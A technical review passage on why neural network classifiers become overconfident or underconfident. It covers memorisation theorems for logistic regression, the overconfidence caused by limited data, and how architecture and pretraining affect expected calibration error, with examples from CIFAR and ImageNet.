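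These theorems assume that nothing limits the size of the weights. Weight decay limits it, because the penalty for larger weights eventually exceeds the tiny reduction in loss they bring. The theorems also describe training that continues forever, and because the weights grow only logarithmically, a real network can still be far from the limit when training ends.

### A theorem about noisy labels

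Growing weights do no harm if the network starts out underconfident, so it matters whether the probabilities were ever good before the weights grew too large. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) answer this question for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns $w \cdot x$ into a probability.

They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose total variance is finite. Each label is $+1$ or $-1$, and the probability of $+1$ is

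$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x \cdot w^*}}$$

for some true weight vector $w^*$. The model therefore has the right form, and only its weights are unknown. The true logit $x \cdot w^*$ has a limited variance, which keeps the labels noisy however many examples there are. Its standard deviation is written $\|w^*\|_\Sigma$. Finally, the inputs vary in at least as many independent directions as there are training examples, so some weight vector fits every label, noise included.

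Wu and colleagues define the calibration error of a weight vector as

$$C(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,p(w; x) - \Pr(y=1 \mid x)\,\bigr|^2$$

where $p(w;x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $+1$. This is a stricter measure than ECE, because a model that ignores the differences between inputs can have an ECE of zero but not a $C$ of zero.

The positive result concerns gradient descent that starts from zero and stops at a well-chosen moment. If $w^*$ has a finite length, a suitable moment is the first step at which the training loss is no higher than it would be under the true weights. To get below that level, the model has to fit noise. A more general version of the rule also works when $w^*$ has infinite length. It compares the model with a truncated vector $w^*_{0:k}$, which keeps only the $k$ components of $w^*$ that contribute most to the logit. With probability at least $1-\delta$,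 the expected loss on new data then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*_{0:k}\|^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} + \|w^*_{k:\infty}\|_\Sigma^2$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The first term is the price of estimating $k$ components from limited data, and the second is the signal in the components left out. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both go to zero. The calibration error $C$ is at most half the excess loss, so it goes to zero as well.

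Nobody can apply this rule in practice, because $w^*$ is unknown. The theorem shows only that gradient descent passes through a well-calibrated model at some point during training. A later section discusses how well engineers can find that point using held-out data.

If training continues, the predicted probabilities become inaccurate. Wu and colleagues prove that for any sequence of weight vectors whose length goes to infinity while its direction settles, the expected loss on new data goes to infinity and the calibration error ends up at least $e^{-c\|w^*\|_\Sigma}$, where $c$ is a constant. This happens because the predicted probability for almost every input goes to 0 or 1 as the weights grow. If the true probability is 0.7, its squared difference from the prediction is then at least 0.09, and averaging such differences over all inputs gives a positive number. The bound does not depend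 on $n$, so more data does not help as long as the model can still fit all of it.

This holds for every direction, including that of $w^*$, so a model can have exactly the right decision boundary and still give very inaccurate probabilities because its weight vector is too long. In this theorem, memorisation harms the probabilities indirectly, by letting the weights grow.

Memorising the training set can also spoil the direction of the weights. For problems in which only a few components of $w^*$ matter and the number of input directions is somewhat larger than $n$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate above the best possible one by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. This bound shrinks so slowly that halving its value at 1,000 examples would take $10^{12}$ examples. Since the excess error is at most $2\sqrt{C}$, no memorising classifier on such a problem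 can have a small $C$ with a realistic amount of data, even after its weights are shortened.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulation that has 2,000 input dimensions and 1,000 training examples. The variance of dimension $i$ is $1/i^2$, and the first 100 components of $w^*$ are 1 and the rest are 0. The true logit therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so even a classifier that knew $w^*$ would be wrong about 29% of the time. To fit the whole training set, gradient descent has to reproduce roughly 290 labels that differ from the more probable class. If training stops at a suitable time, the loss and the error rate on new data are both close to the best possible. Both get worse as the model begins to fit every label.

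The labels of CIFAR-10 must be far cleaner than those in the simulation, since the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues predicted 86% of the held-out labels correctly. The held-out error also kept falling after the CIFAR-10 network in the table above had memorised its training set, whereas in the simulation the error rose. The simulation is therefore a better model of the loss than of accuracy.

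### From small networks to ResNets

Neural networks were not always overconfident. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, including medical data and letter recognition, with 4,000 training cases each. Neural networks gave some of the best probabilities. Their reliability diagrams closely followed the diagonal, and using another 1,000 cases to adjust their outputs helped a little on one problem and hardly at all on the others.

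These diagrams make the networks look somewhat better calibrated than was typical, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes for each problem and displayed the one with the best calibration. Logistic regression was also well calibrated. It had at most about 200 inputs for 4,000 cases, and a model with so few weights usually can't fit every label. Its remaining errors would have kept its weights finite, as the memorisation view predicts.

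Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues got a very different result. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but divided into 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

To find out what had changed, they varied one ingredient at a time:

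| Ingredient | Networks, CIFAR-100 unless stated | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | ResNets with 64 filters per layer | ECE rose substantially with more layers |
| Width | ResNets with 14 layers | ECE rose substantially with more filters per layer |
| Batch normalisation | 6-layer convolutional network | ECE rose, although accuracy improved slightly |
| Weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | ECE fell with stronger decay, well past the point of best accuracy |

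Guo and colleagues argue that after a network classifies almost all training images correctly, it can reduce its loss further by raising its confidence, and that a larger network can take this further. Weight decay fits this account best, because it acts directly on the size of the weights. Batch normalisation fits less easily. It may matter because it makes networks easier to train, so that they memorise the training set sooner, but Guo and colleagues could not say how it affects the probabilities. Its effect persisted at both low and high learning rates.

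They also trained another 110-layer ResNet for 500 passes over CIFAR-100, cutting the learning rate tenfold after passes 250 and 375. Test error and test cross-entropy both fell suddenly after the first cut. The error then kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while the cross-entropy rose. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network's gain in accuracy came with worse probabilities. They proposed dividing all the logits by one number, which undoes the kind of growth shown in the worked example.

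"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" says that it cannot "claim causality", and its experiments leave room for other explanations. A deeper or wider ResNet has more capacity to memorise, but it also computes different functions and trains differently. None of the four comparisons varied memorisation alone. Even the smallest ResNets were somewhat miscalibrated.

Newer experiments follow the margins more directly. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained a small perceptron with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and measured its ECE throughout, on both training and test images. On the training images, ECE rose at first and later fell towards zero. They prove that this has to happen once every training margin is positive. For $K$ classes and training margins $m_1, \dots, m_n$,

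$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}$$

so growing margins squeeze the training ECE from both sides. A similar upper bound holds on test images, but there it offers no protection. A misclassified image has a negative margin, so it adds more than 1 to the sum, and it adds more still as the logits grow.

Muon, a recent training algorithm that evens out the size of its updates in different directions, produced the widest gap between training and test in these experiments. Its training margins were unusually large and its training ECE was close to zero, but its test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues suspect that such margins are fragile, meaning they are large at the training images but collapse if the image changes slightly. To test this, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with extra penalties that discourage fragile margins.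 With Muon, the test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019, and accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.7%.

The improvement supports their explanation, but another result from the same experiment fits it less well. Without the penalties, stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm, had a test ECE of 0.081, slightly worse than Muon's. If large training margins were all that mattered, Muon should have had the worst ECE. The comparison is not quite fair, because the network trained with stochastic gradient descent was also less accurate, and because Morosini and colleagues measured each network at its best point on held-out data, before the margins had grown as far as they could. They also note that they studied only small image classifiers and that their bounds may be loose.

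### When confidence reaches 1

The growth of the logits has a natural end point. Suppose the confidence is practically 1 on every held-out image. All the predictions then fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 1 and the accuracy is the overall accuracy, so

$$\text{ECE} = |\text{accuracy} - 1| = \text{test error}$$

The choice of bins makes little difference. For any bins, ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another in the overall gap but not in ECE. If average confidence is 0.99, ECE is therefore at least the test error minus 0.01. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so for a network with the same accuracy, the overall gap could be at most 0.01 larger.

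Feng and colleagues derive the same equality for a network that has memorised noisy labels. Their proof assumes that the training set contains every possible input, each with a single randomly drawn label, so that memorising it determines the prediction for every input. No real training set contains every possible input, but the equality holds whenever the confidence reaches 1, whatever the cause.

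A ten-class network trained on random labels has a test error of 90%, so its ECE would approach 0.9 as its confidence neared 100%. Attri and Guth's networks were moving toward that value, as they grew more confident on unseen images while their accuracy stayed near chance. With true labels, the maximum overconfidence is much lower. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had a test error of 14.25%, so its average confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 0.1425.

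The ceiling also explains how ECE can improve while cross-entropy worsens for the same network. In Soudry and colleagues' experiment, the held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, which lowered the ceiling on overconfidence from 0.124 to 0.089. Cross-entropy, which has no ceiling, more than doubled. When a network is near the limit, its ECE improves whenever its accuracy does, even if its mistakes become more extreme.

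How close a real network comes to the limit depends on its held-out logits, which memorisation alone does not determine. Suppose a linear classifier's training margins have reached 10, and a held-out image is so close to the decision boundary that its winning logit leads by only 1. The classifier gives its training labels a probability of 0.99995, but its confidence on the held-out image is just 0.73. To raise that to 0.88, the training margins would have to reach 20, which takes about 22,000 times as many steps. If the classifier is right on nine out of ten such images, it is still underconfident about them, even though it has memorised its training set.

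## The view that limited data makes any fitted classifier overconfident

A classifier can be overconfident without memorising anything. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved this for logistic regression when the model has the right form, has far more training examples than weights, and can't fit all the labels. They argue that fitting any finite sample also fits some of its noise, which is enough to make the probabilities too extreme.

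### A theorem about logistic regression

Each input consists of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The probability that its label is 1 rather than 0 is $s(w_* \cdot x)$, where $w_*$ is the true weight vector and $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training picks the weights $\hat w$ with the lowest average cross-entropy on $n$ examples, without regularisation. The calibration error at level $p$ is

$$\Delta_p = p - \Pr(y = 1 \mid \text{the model predicts } p)$$

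For $p$ above 0.5, a positive $\Delta_p$ means overconfidence. Predictions below 0.5 mirror those above.

Bai and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio. If $d/n$ is small enough, $\Delta_p$ converges to a positive value at every $p$ between 0.5 and 1. This value is approximately $C_p \cdot d/n$, where $C_p$ depends on $p$ and on the length of $w_*$, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the overconfidence. For a true vector of length 1, their expression gives a $C_p$ of about 1.3 at $p = 0.9$. With 100 examples per weight, predictions of 90% are therefore right about 88.7% of the time.

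The overconfidence comes from a mild form of memorisation, in which every training example pulls the weights slightly towards its own label. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows that, in the large-sample limit, the logit of a training example with label $y$ and predicted probability $\hat p$ exceeds the logit of a comparable new example by $\lambda(y - \hat p)$. With 20 examples per weight and a true weight vector of length 1, $\lambda$ is about a quarter, so the logit of an example labelled 1 with a predicted probability of 0.6 is about 0.1 higher than it would be for a comparable new example. This can't be detected by rescaling the logits on the training set, because the fit has already minimised the training loss. On new data, multiplying all the logits by a constant below 1 would lower the loss.

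### Weights that are too long and point slightly the wrong way

Suppose the model gives a new input the logit $L = \hat w \cdot x$, and so the probability $p = s(L)$. This fixes the component of $x$ along $\hat w$, which is $L/\|\hat w\|$. Because the inputs are Gaussian, it says nothing about the components in other directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_*$, the true logit is therefore a multiple of $L$ plus Gaussian noise, and averaging over a standard Gaussian variable $Z$ gives

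$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[s\left(\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta \cdot L + \|w_*\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

Suppose the true length is 1, the fitted length is 1.25 and the cosine is 0.95. A prediction of 0.90 has a logit of 2.197. Multiplying the logit by 0.95/1.25 reduces it to 1.67, a probability of 0.842. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.31 lowers the average slightly further, to 0.837, because the logistic curve flattens out above zero, so a fall in the logit lowers the probability more than an equal rise increases it.

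| Fitted length | Cosine | How often predictions of 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 90.0% |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 85.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 88.6% |
| 1.25 | 0.95 | 83.7% |
| 0.93 | 0.95 | 90.0% |

In this example the extra length does more harm than the wrong direction. But restoring the true length would not be enough, because a vector that points slightly the wrong way gives less information about the label than the true one, so it has to be shorter to be calibrated. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) finds the same in a model where each class is a Gaussian cloud, and there the right length is exactly $\|w_*\|\cos\theta$.

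The errors can be much larger than in the table. Sur and Candès (2018) developed the theory on which Bai and colleagues build, in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. They simulated 4,000 examples with 800 inputs, a ratio that textbooks often treat as reasonably safe. The true logits had a standard deviation of 2.24, and the labels were too noisy for the model to fit them all. The fitted weights were centred on about 1.5 times their true values. Where the true weight was zero, the fitted weights had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with the 2.66 predicted by classical theory. The fitted weight vector was therefore about 1.8 times as long as the true one, and the cosine of the angle between them was about 0.85. According to the formula, predictions of 90% would be right only about 70% of the time.

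### Why classical statistics missed the bias

Classical theory assumes that the number of inputs $d$ stays fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows. Under that assumption, $\sqrt{n}\,\Delta_p$ approaches a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so a fitted model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. This is consistent with the theorem of Bai and colleagues, because the bias towards overconfidence shrinks like $d/n$, while the random variation between training sets shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $d$ fixed, the bias shrinks faster, and random variation determines whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The bias stays constant if $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, while the random variation still shrinks to zero.

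For 2,000 examples and a true vector of length 1, $\Delta_{0.9}$ has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. With five inputs, the bias is only about a third of a point, so underconfidence is common. With 100 inputs, the bias is six to seven points, and an underconfident fit would be extremely rare.

### Simulations and photographs

Bai and colleagues simulated the case with 2,000 examples and 100 inputs, and the fitted model was overconfident at every confidence level. They also varied $d/n$ from 0.01 to 0.25 while keeping 100 inputs. Overconfidence grew with the ratio, and the calibration curves nearly matched the theory's predictions, even though the theory describes the limit of infinitely many inputs.

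They then trained a logistic classifier on photographs, which are not Gaussian, using the raw pixels of the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 numbers per image. It was overconfident on held-out images. This could have happened because a linear model is wrong for photographs, so they drew new labels at random from the fitted model's probabilities and trained a second classifier on those. A linear model was exactly right for the new labels, yet the overconfidence was worse. A wrong model therefore can't fully explain the first result.

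### A classifier that is underconfident

Limited data does not always produce overconfidence. The result depends on the activation function, the curve that turns logits into probabilities. Bai and colleagues extended their theorem to other smooth, symmetric curves, each with a matching loss function. When there are many examples per weight, a curve that bends downwards everywhere above zero, as the logistic curve does, produces overconfidence at every level. They also found a curve that does not. Apart from minor smoothing, it is

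$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi$$

and equals 0 below that range and 1 above it. Just above zero this curve bends upwards, so averaging over the noise in the true logit raises the probability instead of lowering it. In simulations the fitted model was underconfident, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. No curve can produce underconfidence at every level, because probabilities can't exceed 1 and the curve has to bend downwards somewhere. The counterexample shows that the logistic curve matters to the proof, but it gives little reason to expect underconfidence in practice.

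### How regularisation strength changes the sign

A penalty on large weights shortens $\hat w$ and can also change its direction. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, worked out the effect exactly for a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda$ now stands for its strength. Their labels follow a probit model, which uses the cumulative Gaussian distribution $\Phi$ instead of the logistic curve. With the true length set to 1 and a label-noise level of $\tau$, the calibration error of the logistic classifier is

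$$\Delta_p = p - \Phi\left(\frac{\cos\theta \cdot L / \|\hat w\|}{\sqrt{\sin^2\theta + \tau^2}}\right)$$

The error again depends only on the length and the angle, which can be computed from $\lambda$, $\tau$ and the number of examples per weight. With a weak penalty, the classifier is overconfident. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink until the classifier becomes underconfident, so for any chosen confidence level, some penalty strength in between gives the right probability.

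Engineers usually choose $\lambda$ to minimise either the error rate or the cross-entropy on held-out data. In this model, the two criteria gave almost the same accuracy. Choosing by cross-entropy usually led to much less overconfidence, and even to slight underconfidence when data were scarce. With plentiful, noisy data, choosing by error rate gave better calibration. The same conflict arises in deciding when to stop training, which a later section covers.

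At the other extreme, with almost no penalty and a noise level of 2, the training data become separable below about 2.4 examples per weight. The weights then grow without limit, as in the memorisation theorems, and $\Delta_p$ approaches $p - 0.5$. This is because a model with very large weights gives a moderate probability such as 0.75 only to inputs almost exactly on its decision boundary, and on average those are equally likely to belong to either class. The overconfidence grows steadily as examples become scarcer and peaks when the model can fit every label, so memorisation in this model is the extreme case of the limited-data effect.

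More data can't remove the error that comes from fitting the wrong kind of curve. The classifier used a logistic curve but the labels came from a probit one, so $\Delta_{0.75}$ levelled off at about 0.0011 as the number of examples grew, instead of falling to zero. That error is negligible here, but a model whose form is badly wrong could be left with a much larger one.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a finite-sample bound on smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. A weak penalty tightens one part of the bound but loosens another, because it leaves the model freer to fit noise, so an intermediate penalty again gives the best guarantee. The bound limits the size of the error but not its direction, so the model could be either overconfident or underconfident.

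### More parameters on the same data

In logistic regression, each added input adds a weight, so one can't tell whether overconfidence comes from the number of weights or from the difficulty of learning about many inputs. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*. They used a random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values while only the last layer is trained. Changing the network's width changes the number of trained weights without changing the data.

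With two training examples per input dimension and a tiny regularisation penalty, overconfidence peaked near the width at which the network could just fit every training label. Adding weights beyond that point reduced overconfidence, so more parameters do not always mean more overconfidence, though the penalty matters here because it keeps the weights finite. When Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty for the best accuracy, the network was overconfident at every width, and its overconfidence still peaked. Choosing the penalty for the lowest cross-entropy gave better calibration, and the network went from overconfident to underconfident as it grew wider.

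### Correcting the probabilities

If length and angle determine the error, estimating them should make it possible to correct it. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, replace the model's probability with the average in the formula of Bai and colleagues, using an estimate of the angle. They prove that the result is calibrated in the limit of many examples and many inputs. They also tested the correction on features that a pretrained ResNet-34 extracted from CIFAR-10 images, with 300 training examples, 512 features per image and simulated labels. They had to supply the true angle in this test, because their estimate of it was unstable on real features. With the true angle, the correction lowered the ECE from 0.124 to 0.020.

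Park and Lee estimate the pull of the training examples from the fitted probabilities and subtract it from the logits. This shows how the model would perform on new data without needing any new data. Medical statisticians often use the bootstrap for the same purpose, refitting the model to resampled versions of the training set to decide how much to shrink the weights. Park and Lee prove that the bootstrap shrinks the weights too little when the inputs carry only a weak signal. As the signal vanishes, the bootstrap roughly halves the weights, when they should be shrunk to zero.

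### How much this explains in deep networks

These theorems cover linear classifiers and networks with a random first layer. In a deep network, training also shapes the features that the last layer uses, which none of the theorems describes. With 512 features and 50,000 training images, $d/n$ is about 0.01, which suggests that the last layer would cause around one percentage point of overconfidence if its features were fixed. Bai and colleagues cite a network that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. The comparison is rough, because the theorem covers two classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, but fitting the last layer to limited data can hardly account for a gap of 15 points on its own. Most of the gap probably comes from fitting the earlier layers to the same images.

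The theory is more directly relevant when engineers keep a pretrained network's features and train only a new last layer on a few hundred examples. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) tests this case with 555 CIFAR-10 images of dogs and deer and 512 features per image. The new layer separated the training images perfectly. On new images, the logits of each class followed a bell curve that extended onto the wrong side of the boundary. On the training images, that part of the curve was missing because the fit had moved those logits up to the smallest margin on the correct side.

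## The view that architecture and pretraining decide calibration

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that larger generations of image classifiers were no longer more overconfident than earlier ones. Some of the largest and most accurate classifiers of the time were also among the best calibrated. They suggested that architecture, meaning the kinds of layers in a network and how they connect, explained much of this. The finding is evidence against Wang's view, in *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), that the high capacity of modern networks is the underlying cause of poor calibration, because overconfidence should then increase with each larger generation.

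### Families of image classifiers

They measured 180 networks from 16 families on ImageNet. The table lists the families they discussed most. All except CLIP finished training on the labelled ImageNet images, most of them after pretraining on another collection. CLIP learned to match images with text, and it classifies a photograph by picking the class name that fits best.

| Family | Design | Pretraining |
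|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | None |
| BiT | ResNet | Large labelled collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional, related to ResNet | Social media images with hashtags |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
| Vision Transformer | Cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other | Large labelled collections |
| MLP-Mixer | Multilayer perceptrons only | Large labelled collections |
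| CLIP | ResNet or Vision Transformer | Images with text |

The Vision Transformers, MLP-Mixers and BiT networks were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ImageNet networks of Guo and colleagues. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. The next table compares two pairs of networks that differ in size or length of pretraining.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Vision Transformer | 80.6% | 0.010 |
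| Larger Vision Transformer | 88.2% | 0.017 |
| 101-layer BiT, shorter pretraining | 76.8% | 0.019 |
| 101-layer BiT, longer pretraining | 82.4% | 0.028 |

The larger Vision Transformer had an error rate of 0.118. Its ECE would also have been 0.118 if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer, but its actual ECE was far lower.

Within most families, larger networks made clearly fewer errors but had a slightly higher ECE. Minderer and colleagues think the gain in accuracy is usually worth the higher ECE. They compared the costs of using two BiT networks when a user can reject low-confidence predictions for a fixed fee. The larger network was 8 points more accurate, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. It cost less to use unless the user rejected more than about 70% of the predictions.

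### The argument for architecture

At any given accuracy, the Vision Transformers had a lower ECE than the BiT networks. Changing a BiT network's size changed both its accuracy and its ECE, but never gave it the same combination of the two as a Vision Transformer. Longer pretraining had the same kind of effect as greater size.

The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For a 50-layer network, the ECE after temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one number chosen on held-out data) was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. For a wider, 101-layer network, it was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236.

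"Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Minderer et al., 2021) concluded that size and pretraining do not fully explain the differences in calibration between model families, and that architecture is probably a major factor. The two best-calibrated families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, do not use convolutions. However, the evidence for architecture is by elimination, and the families also differed in training details that the experiments did not vary separately.

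Some of the differences are also close to the limit of what ECE can measure. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 test images into 100 bins of 400. Even if a network is perfectly calibrated, its measured accuracy in a bin will miss its confidence by chance. If its true accuracy in the bin is $p$, the average miss is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{400}}$$

which is 0.020 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.012 at 90%. An ECE of 0.010 or 0.019 could therefore be largely noise. The noise is smaller for more accurate networks, so it can't explain why the larger Vision Transformer had the higher ECE. But it can distort comparisons: among BiT networks after temperature scaling, whether the more accurate ones had a higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins. The ranking of the families is more secure, because it was much the same under cross-entropy and squared error, which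 need no bins.

### What temperature scaling leaves behind

Before temperature scaling, the calibration results for Vision Transformers, MLP-Mixers and BiT overlapped. After scaling, the families separated clearly, and BiT was less well calibrated than the other two but better calibrated than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. BiT's results after scaling also agreed with those of Guo and colleagues for temperature-scaled ResNets.

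This weakens the case that architecture explains overconfidence. Temperature scaling corrects confidence that is too high or too low on average. The differences that remain after scaling come from errors that a single temperature cannot correct, such as overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others. Architecture may well explain those differences. But BiT networks were well calibrated even before scaling, and they are ResNets, like the network that Guo and colleagues found so overconfident. Using a ResNet is therefore not enough to produce severe overconfidence.

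### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Minderer and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation, at five strengths. Error rates and ECE generally rose as the corruption got stronger, but ECE rose more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers. Larger networks also kept their calibration better than smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern on clean images. The families ranked similarly on newly collected photographs, on drawings and sculptures of the same classes, and on photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

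The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family seemed to become better calibrated as images became more corrupted. It was underconfident on clean images, and corruption usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancelled out. After temperature scaling on clean images, its ECE rose with corruption, as it did for the other families. It was the only family trained with label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower value. Minderer and colleagues think this may explain the underconfidence.

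### Convolutional networks with newer training methods

The older convolutional networks in these comparisons lacked several features that engineers had introduced with transformers. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, adopts many of them while keeping convolutions. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared it with transformers pretrained on the same data, the 21,000-class version of ImageNet. The most accurate convolutional network was better calibrated than the most accurate transformer on ordinary ImageNet images, but neither design was consistently better calibrated when the comparison included other kinds of images.

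Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared more closely matched networks. Their ConvNeXt had 89 million weights and their Vision Transformer had 87 million. Both were pretrained on the same data and reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that convolutions harm calibration.

They then tested the same two designs trained with CLIP's method on 400 million images with text. Both were overconfident on ImageNet and on the drawings and sculptures. On the drawings and sculptures, they were more accurate than the networks trained on labels but had a higher ECE. Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that training data and objectives may matter more than architecture. Their CLIP results also differ from those of Minderer and colleagues, but they used an open reproduction of CLIP, while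 Minderer and colleagues used OpenAI's original networks. If the choice of CLIP network can change the result this much, we can't reliably predict how well calibrated a network will be from knowing that it is a CLIP network or a Vision Transformer.

### Hundreds of classifiers and thousands of designs

A larger sample shows how much calibration can differ between networks of the same design. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from public collections. The best-calibrated was a small Vision Transformer with an ECE of 0.0054, and a group of Vision Transformers outperformed every other design. But other Vision Transformers did much worse, even when trained on a similar amount of data. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings and found no clear reason for the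 difference. One of the successful training methods used no pretraining.

Across all 523 networks, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or number of weights. Within a family the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. Larger networks were worse calibrated in DLA, a convolutional family, but better calibrated in XCiT, a transformer family. Size therefore affects calibration, but there is no general rule for whether larger networks are better or worse calibrated.

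The training method that helped most was distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the probabilities of another network, its teacher. It usually lowered ECE, even when the teacher was much worse calibrated. Galil and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the teacher's probabilities are less extreme than the labels, so a student that memorised them would not become fully certain.

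These 523 networks came from many laboratories with different training methods. Tao, Zhu and colleagues compared designs more evenly in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), using a collection that others had built for automated architecture search. It contains 39,234 small convolutional designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, for a total of 117,702 networks. Some designs differ in the operations that connect their layers, and the others differ in the number of filters per layer.

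If architecture determined calibration, a design that was well calibrated on one dataset would usually be well calibrated on others. Tao and colleagues tested this on the designs with different operations. The rankings by ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had little in common, although the two datasets contain similar photographs. The CIFAR-10 ranking had no correlation with the ranking on reduced ImageNet, and among the 1,000 most accurate designs the correlation was negative. A design's ECE on CIFAR-10 before temperature scaling also barely predicted its rank afterwards. Eleven transformers showed similar patterns.

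The effect of width depended on the dataset too. On reduced ImageNet, ECE rose from about 0.03 to 0.08 as the number of filters per layer grew from 8 to 64. On CIFAR-10, width made only a modest difference. A plausible reason, on the memorisation view, is that networks make few errors on CIFAR-10 and overconfidence can't exceed the error rate. Tao and colleagues' result supports Guo and colleagues' finding that wider networks are more overconfident, but only on the harder datasets.

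### Networks that are underconfident

By 2025 some of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers were underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks (a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA). All three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, so if it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was only about 77%. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, which made ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two.

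The Vision Transformers in this comparison and in that of Vishniakov and colleagues have the same basic design. Yet before scaling, one had a lower ECE than ConvNeXt and the other had a higher one, most likely because they were trained differently.

On newly collected photographs, the ECE of the three newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. At least part of the newer networks' improvement came not from robustness but from their underconfidence offsetting the overconfidence that new data causes, as Minderer and colleagues saw in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. For EVA, temperature scaling on clean images removed this underconfidence and raised ECE on heavily corrupted images, by 0.018 at the second-highest corruption strength and 0.034 at the highest.

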